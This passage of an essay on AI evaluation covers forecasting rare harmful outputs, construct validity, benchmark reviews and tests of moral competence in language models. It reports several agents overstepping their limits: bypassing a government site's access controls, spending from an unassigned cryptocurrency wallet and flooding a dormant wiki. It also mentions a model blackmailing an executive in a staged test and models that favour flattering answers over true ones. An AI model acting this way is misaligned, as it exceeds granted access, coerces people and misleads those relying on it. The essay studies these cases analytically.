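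*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to get more information from a small test. Evaluators normally record only whether each prompt produced a harmful answer. But a prompt that produced a harmless answer might still have had a small chance of producing a harmful one, and researchers with access to a model's probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer directly. This chance is far higher for some prompts than for others, and the highest chance found tends to rise steadily as researchers try more prompts.

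Jones and colleagues use a result from the statistics of extreme values to predict how fast it rises. If p is the highest chance we expect among n prompts, then for large n

−log p = C / nᵏ

where C and k are numbers estimated from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. This means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p by the same amount. In the following made-up example, it divides it by 1.5.

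| Number of prompts | −log p (base 10) | Chance of harm from the most dangerous prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

An evaluator who ran the first 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But she could infer from the trend that 100,000 prompts would probably include one that produces harm fairly often.

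The researchers tested the method by using 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance that any one of 90,000 prompts would succeed at a task such as getting instructions for making dangerous chemicals. 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is rough, but much more informative than a report of no failures. However, the same AI model wrote the prompts in both sets. The method assumes that future prompts will be like the ones in the test, but people trying to misuse a model will change their approach when it fails.

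### Nineteen incidents without a denominator

Developers also learn about rare failures when they happen. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used the wallet to make a payment.

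These cases are excellent evidence that agents sometimes misbehave in real use. The blackmail study left open whether a model would do in reality what it did in a story, but that question doesn't arise for the hospital data. We can't tell from these cases how *often* agents misbehave, because calculating a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of tasks the agents carried out. Nineteen incidents would be a rate of about one in 5,000 if the agents had carried out 100,000 tasks, but about one in 500 million if they had carried out ten billion.

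The numerator is also uncertain. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later, so others may still be undiscovered. Some were known but unpublished. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, and that OpenAI then acknowledged it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode. It is also unclear whether those posts should count as one incident or many.

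The May and June figures could reflect a particular model, a larger number of tasks or closer checking of those months, so they don't show that agents got worse in May. Nor does a lack of published incidents show that a company's agents behave better, since a company that looks harder and publishes more will seem worse. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists choices that differ between reporting systems, including who reports, what counts as an incident and how reporting is enforced. To turn its list of incidents into a rate, OpenAI would have to publish how many tasks it checked and what share of incidents its checks usually catch.

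### Good ratings and pupils' learning

A test can use real cases and still fail to predict whether a model will do any good. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of maths lessons from American primary schools on seven aspects of teaching. They compared these ratings with the judgements of trained experts who had watched the lessons on video, and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year, adjusted for differences such as the pupils' earlier results.

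The researchers checked whether a model put pairs of lessons in the same order as the other measure did. Ignoring ties, their statistic, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If a model put 60% of pairs in the same order as the experts did and 40% in the opposite order, tau would be 0.2. A negative tau means that the model tends to rate the wrong lesson higher.

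The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' were no better at identifying the classes that learned more, and were often worse. Their ratings were often negatively related to learning. A school that chose the model with the most expert-like ratings could therefore reward the wrong teachers.

Combined ratings matched learning even less closely, whether they were the ratings on which all the models agreed or averages that gave more weight to models with good scores on teaching benchmarks. Hardy and Kim used generalizability theory to trace the errors and found that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of them. They suspect that the models share a bias because the models were trained on similar text, which contains very few real lessons.

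Some of the mismatch was unavoidable. A model's input covered only part of one lesson, while the measure of learning covered a whole year and was imprecise, so even an excellent judge of teaching would have got many pairs wrong. These limits can explain a weak relationship, but they don't easily explain a consistently negative one.

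## Construct validity: whether the cases measure the quality named

Hardy and Kim's models rated real lessons, but classes whose lessons got higher ratings often learned less. Rating more lessons would only have measured this mismatch more precisely. Other tests, too, can use many properly chosen cases and still measure something other than the quality named in the conclusion.

Suppose researchers have a bank of 50,000 reasoning questions with four options each, and they draw 1,000 at random. Two models both get 70% right. Model A works out the answers, while model B picks the longest option, which is correct 70% of the time because the question writers worded the right answers more carefully. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so both scores are good estimates of how the models would do on the whole bank, but only model A's score has much to do with reasoning. Drawing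 another 10,000 questions from the same bank would leave both scores at about 70%. If the researchers instead padded the wrong options until all four were equally long, model B's score would drop to about 25%.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a test meant to measure how well people interpret data, but scores depended strongly on a general tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question was about.

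### Cronbach and Meehl's network

Some tests don't need a theory of what they measure. An employer who uses a test to predict job performance can compare the scores with people's later work. A teacher who wants to know how many of 2,000 French words a pupil has learned can test a random sample of them. Neither method is enough for a quality such as anxiety, because no single outcome or list of tasks fully defines it.

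Cronbach and Meehl define such a quality by its relations to other things. They call the system of relations a nomological network ("nomological" means "relating to laws"). Some of its laws connect one unobservable quality to another, as when a theory links anxiety to self-esteem. Others connect a quality to something we can observe, such as sweating, or connect two observable things. At least some of the laws must involve observable things, or nobody could test the theory. To validate a test, researchers use the network to predict how its scores should relate to other measurements, then check those predictions.

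Their main example is an imaginary test that might measure proneness to anxiety. The table shows how its scores correlate with other measurements. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Other measurement | Correlation with the test |
|---|---|
| Sweating palms on hearing of a failed psychology exam | 0.50 |
| Tenseness, as rated by fraternity brothers | 0.45 |
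| Loss of mental efficiency after painful electric shocks | 0.55 |
| Score on an existing anxiety scale | 0.68 |
| Social class, career aims and values | Negligible |

The sweating result could also be explained if the test measured academic ambition and ambitious students sweated more when they failed. In that case scores should be related to career aims, and they aren't. Psychologists call the high correlations in the table convergent evidence, because measures that should correlate do. The negligible ones are discriminant evidence, because they show that the test isn't measuring something else.

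A correlation can also be too high. Older children should do better on an intelligence test, but Cronbach and Meehl would be suspicious of a question whose results correlated 0.95 with age within one primary school, because it would be measuring little except age.

When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, in the measurement used for comparison, or in the theory. Researchers can then revise the network, and sometimes a test ends up more trustworthy than the standard people first judged it by. People originally accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. The readings proved far more regular than our sense of touch, so we now trust the thermometer when the two disagree.

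People can also disagree about what belongs in the network. If I use "aggressive" only for people who attack others and you also use it for people who hide their hostility, the same evidence might convince you that a test measures aggressiveness and convince me that it doesn't.

The method takes a lot of work, and psychologists often skip it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

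### Messick and Kane's argument from score to interpretation

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane held instead that validity lies in the argument from a score to an interpretation or use of it. The same test can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another.

Kane's method has two stages. We write out every claim that an interpretation relies on, then look for evidence for each. The claims usually involve four kinds of inference, which a driving test illustrates:

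1. Scoring: the examiner's marks correctly reflect how the learner drove on this route.
2. Generalisation: the learner would get similar marks on other routes, on other days and from other examiners.
3. Extrapolation: someone who drives well with an examiner in the car also drives well without one.
4. Decision: people who drive this well should have a licence.

Strong evidence for one inference can't make up for a lack of evidence for another. If teenagers drive quite differently once their friends are in the car, a driving test doesn't show how they drive with friends, even if the examiners are perfectly consistent.

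Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that this approach makes validity extremely broad, because it includes the ethical consequences of using a test. The approach also gives little help in deciding what a quality such as reasoning is. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, also argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and what people may do with it. For example, a test that measures mathematical ability very well could still be a terrible way to choose nurses.

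The two approaches are easy to combine. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical qualities typically need a nomological network, so we can treat the network as evidence for one step of the argument.

Denny Borsboom proposed a stricter standard in 2004, under which a test is valid only if the quality exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models, because researchers who look inside them have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition, not for anything as broad as reasoning.

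### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters*, by Andrew Bean, Ryan Othniel Kearns and colleagues, looked at how far AI researchers follow standards like these. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality to be measured | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
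| Chose cases partly because they were easy to get | 27.0% |
| Chose cases only because they were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Chose at least some cases at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The figures for definitions and evidence are less impressive than they look. Nearly half of the definitions were of things with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness, and the figure for evidence includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

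These percentages are somewhat uncertain. When two experts independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, and it can't show whether practice has improved since 2024.

The paper recommends that researchers define the full range of tasks they have in mind, then sample from it at random or draw some cases from each type. A small, well-chosen set can be more valid than a large one. Convenient sources of cases can mislead. For example, a mathematics contest that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how well the model handles awkward numbers.

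Other recommendations would help to catch model B. The review advises researchers to include reworded versions of questions, check whether the required answer format affects results, and separately test any skill that a task needs but isn't meant to measure. It also recommends keeping some questions secret, so that developers can't train on them, and studying the wrong answers. If a model fails a reasoning test mainly because it misreads the questions, its score doesn't measure how well it reasons.

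### Kearns's structured capabilities model

A quirk in one benchmark matters less if we can compare that benchmark with others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that if two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Their scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. Otherwise, we have no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

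However, some language models are better than others at nearly everything. Kearns studied how 4,395 freely available models performed on 19 types of task from BIG-Bench Hard, including counting objects, spotting sarcasm and following objects as people swap them. The average correlation between scores on two types of task was 0.64. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found one dominant factor behind scores like these and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspected that this factor was mostly a stand-in for size, meaning the number of adjustable values inside a model.

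The structured capabilities model is a set of equations that keeps size, capabilities and scores apart. Simplified, it is:

capability = w × log(size) + remainder

adjusted score = (L₁ × capability 1) + (L₂ × capability 2) + … + error

Each w is how fast one capability grows with model size. The remainder allows two language models of the same size to differ in capability. Each L is how much a task depends on a given capability, and the error covers anything peculiar to the task, such as confusing instructions. A rival method, observational scaling laws, has no such error term when it extracts capabilities from scores, so it can count a benchmark's quirks as capability.

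The scores need adjusting because they can't rise above 100%, and guessing keeps them from falling far below c, the share a guesser would get right. The adjustment replaces a score B with log((B − c)/(1 − B)), up to scaling. On a task with two options, an improvement from 90% to 95% then counts twice as much as one from 70% to 75%.

An ordinary analysis of the unadjusted scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first mattered most for tasks such as counting and reading simple formulas, the second for sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes, and the third for keeping track of several steps.

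Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion caused by size. But when the scores were adjusted and size was left out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as when size was included. So the adjustment, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Allowing for size also reduced the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. And even a factor that closely tracks size could be a real ability, just as children's abilities are real though most of their test scores rise with age.

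Kearns then tested whether the capabilities could predict results on unseen tasks. Kearns set aside one type of task at a time and estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to work out how scores depended on those capabilities, then predicted the highest 20%. Across all 19 types, the average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone.

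The structured capabilities model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 task types, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the improvement came from a single task type. The test suggests that estimating capabilities is more useful than looking only at size, but it doesn't show which method estimates them best.

The "unseen" tasks weren't very different from the others either. All 19 were multiple choice, and the option a language model rated most probable counted as its answer. If some language models were better suited to this format, their scores would rise on many tasks at once, and that advantage could look like a capability in the equations. Adding tasks with open-ended answers would be a good way to check.

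### Where should the network come from?

Kearns let the scores determine the factors and interpreted them afterwards. Freiesleben argues that researchers should start with a theory:

1. Write down which simple tasks make up the capability, and how it should relate to other capabilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each simple task, and check that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task.
3. Combine the task scores into a score for the capability, and see whether it correlates with other capabilities as expected.
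4. If it doesn't, revise the benchmarks or the theory.

For reasoning, Freiesleben would begin with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities. In the proposed network, models that reason well should also have good working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), but reasoning should be unrelated to emotional intelligence. The argument for using a human theory is that people who hear that a model can reason will assume the same things about it as about a person who can reason.

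Kearns thinks it is a mistake to import whole theories of human ability, because people and language models are such different systems. Some evidence supports this. When Ilić and Gignac sorted benchmark tasks into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the grouping didn't fit the scores acceptably. Freiesleben accepts that a network for language models may eventually look different from the human one.

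I find Freiesleben's advice that researchers should often suspect the benchmarks first when theory and scores conflict more worrying. This is sensible for now, given what the review of 445 benchmarks found, but someone who always did it would never discover that the theory was wrong. For example, the tasks in Kearns's data nearly all correlate positively, so a test of emotional intelligence would probably correlate with tests of reasoning too. That might be because the tests are bad, or because language models that are better at one really do tend to be better at the other.

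Still, Freiesleben is right that we need a theory to say what a score means. Statistics can show that scores for counting objects and reading formulas are correlated, but can't settle whether to call what they share "reasoning" or "attention to detail". If researchers write down the relations they expect before they see the scores, other people can check whether the name fits. This is useful even if the expected relations don't come from human psychology.

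### From moral dilemmas to moral competence

Claims about the morality of language models show how far an interpretation can go beyond the score it is based on. Scientific American describes a study in which 900 people rated moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the New York Times. The participants rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The researchers said that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning.

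The ratings show that people liked the advice. But developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that such training has led models to favour answers that appeal to evaluators over true ones. We would therefore expect a model that is good at pleasing people to get high ratings, whether or not it is good at ethics.

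In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in Nature for testing this properly. According to UAB Reporter (2026), published by the university where co-author Joshua May teaches, they distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them *because of* the morally relevant considerations.

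Suppose a researcher gives a model 500 written dilemmas with two options each, and the model picks the same option as a panel of ethicists in 90% of them. A hospital wants to know whether the model is morally competent enough to advise staff. We need Kane's four inferences to get from the answers to the hospital's decision, and a fifth about why the model answered as it did.

| Inference | Evidence it needs |
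|---|---|
| Scoring: the model got 90% right | Good reasons to accept the panel's verdicts as correct |
| Generalisation: it would get about 90% of similar dilemmas right | A proper sample of dilemmas, several runs, and other wordings and formats |
| Extrapolation: it would do as well with real problems | Tests on long, untidy cases, and records of what the model does as well as what it says |
| Explanation: it does well because it responds to what matters morally | New dilemmas, matched pairs, and results that rule out memory and flattery |
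| Decision: the hospital should use it | The likely harm from its mistakes, compared with the alternatives |

**Scoring.** If another panel of ethicists would agree with this one on only 90% of the dilemmas, the model may not have made any mistakes. Moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, which the roadmap calls the problem of pluralism. According to the roadmap, a clever test probably can't solve this, and we may need separate evaluations for different cultures. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticises existing evaluations for concentrating on whether models match human judgements.

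A sample of 500 dilemmas can tell us much more than one or two could. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* used a psychological test with only two stories, one about a doctor and one about workers. The hospital needs to know how accurate the model is on dilemmas outside the sample, so how the researcher found the 500 also matters. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) criticises earlier research for using ad hoc collections that don't cover a plausible range of situations. The answer format matters too. The roadmap mentions research in which models gave different, sometimes opposite, answers to the same moral questions when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing an option.

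**Extrapolation.** Written dilemmas, like trolley cases, usually give only the relevant facts. A nurse who asks for advice may mention the patient's refusal of treatment halfway through a long account of the night shift. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can pick out such details. On standard vignettes, the models generally did better than people without training in ethics, but several did worse when the relevant facts were buried among irrelevant ones.

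*A Scalable Approach* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about eight models. Adding morally irrelevant material changed how many moral features they listed, but hardly changed the content of the lists. This is good evidence of stability but weaker evidence of competence, because a model that overlooked a patient's refusal in both the short and long versions of a case would also look stable.

A model's good advice may not predict good behaviour. For example, a model that blackmailed an executive in Anthropic's staged scenario might well have condemned blackmail in a questionnaire.

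*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a concern raised in the roadmap as the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Models have probably seen the standard moral questions in training, so the roadmap calls for new ones, such as an unusual case about artificial insemination.

It also recommends changing one feature of a question at a time. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. Suppose a model gets 90% of the original dilemmas right, and the researcher then edits each one so that the other option becomes the right one. If the model repeats its original choices, it will get only 10% of the edited versions right. A competent model should do about equally well on both. The researcher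 also needs edits that leave the right answer unchanged, like the change from Monday to Tuesday, to catch a model that changes its answer after any edit.

Convergent evidence would help here too, but according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, tests of moral competence each define it differently and lead to different conclusions about what models can do. Discriminant evidence would also be useful. If models' scores on the dilemmas correlated as strongly with general knowledge as with other moral tests, we would have little reason to think the dilemmas measured anything specifically moral.

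Part of the disagreement is about what "morally competent" means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if only agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others can be morally competent, then current language models aren't, whatever they score. Kilov and colleagues assess five more modest skills: identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when more information is needed. A model could have all five without caring about anybody. The hospital may need only these skills, but anyone who reports that the model is "morally competent" should say in which sense.

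*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes testing whether a model's judgements meet certain structural conditions, instead of using human panels. This would avoid the problem of disagreement between ethicists. However, if the conditions only concern how judgements fit together, a model with coherent but horrible values might meet them.

According to the roadmap, these questions need answers before anyone relies on a model for decisions such as allocating organs for transplant. May doesn't believe current AI systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. The 90% figure alone shows the hospital only that the model usually agrees with this panel about these dilemmas.

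### Does a test need to do more than predict?

The psychologist Anne Anastasi argued that we can validate a test objectively only against a specific criterion, and that claiming it measures anything beyond that is "pure speculation". An employer who uses a wooden block puzzle to choose workers doesn't care what ability it measures, as long as the people who do well at it turn out to be good workers. Perhaps the hospital doesn't need to know what its dilemmas measure either, and should just find out whether high scores on them go with good advice.

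For many purposes this is right. The accountant can rely on her random sample of clients' questions whether or not the model "really" understands tax law.

Cronbach and Meehl reply that people often have to make predictions about new situations. A counsellor who knows only that a test predicts sweating after a failed exam can't say how a student will cope with a divorce. If the test measures anxiety, she can use everything else that psychologists know about anxiety. Model B shows what can go wrong without an explanation of what a test measures. Its score of 70% predicts very well how the model will do on the next 1,000 questions from the bank, but becomes useless as soon as somebody words the wrong options more carefully.

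The outcome we want to predict may itself also be a poor measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of rigidity against a psychiatrist's opinion. The psychiatrist calls an easy-going patient rigid, partly because the patient straightened a blotter on the desk. The hospital might use the number of complaints as its criterion, but an adviser who flatters everyone could get few complaints. The hospital was hoping to avoid deciding what good moral advice is, but it would have to decide that to choose a better criterion.

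Training can also break the link between a test's scores and the quality they used to measure. Cronbach and Meehl note that if coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork, the test has poor validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. Anthropic had a similar problem when it trained a model on prompts that closely resembled its blackmail test.

Prediction is still necessary, and Cronbach and Meehl say that nobody can go on claiming that a test measures a quality if the predictions keep failing. The roadmap predicts that proof of moral competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will behave well at scale. Researchers could test this by taking models that agree with the ethicists equally often on ordinary dilemmas and checking whether those that also pass the matched pairs give better advice in real use.
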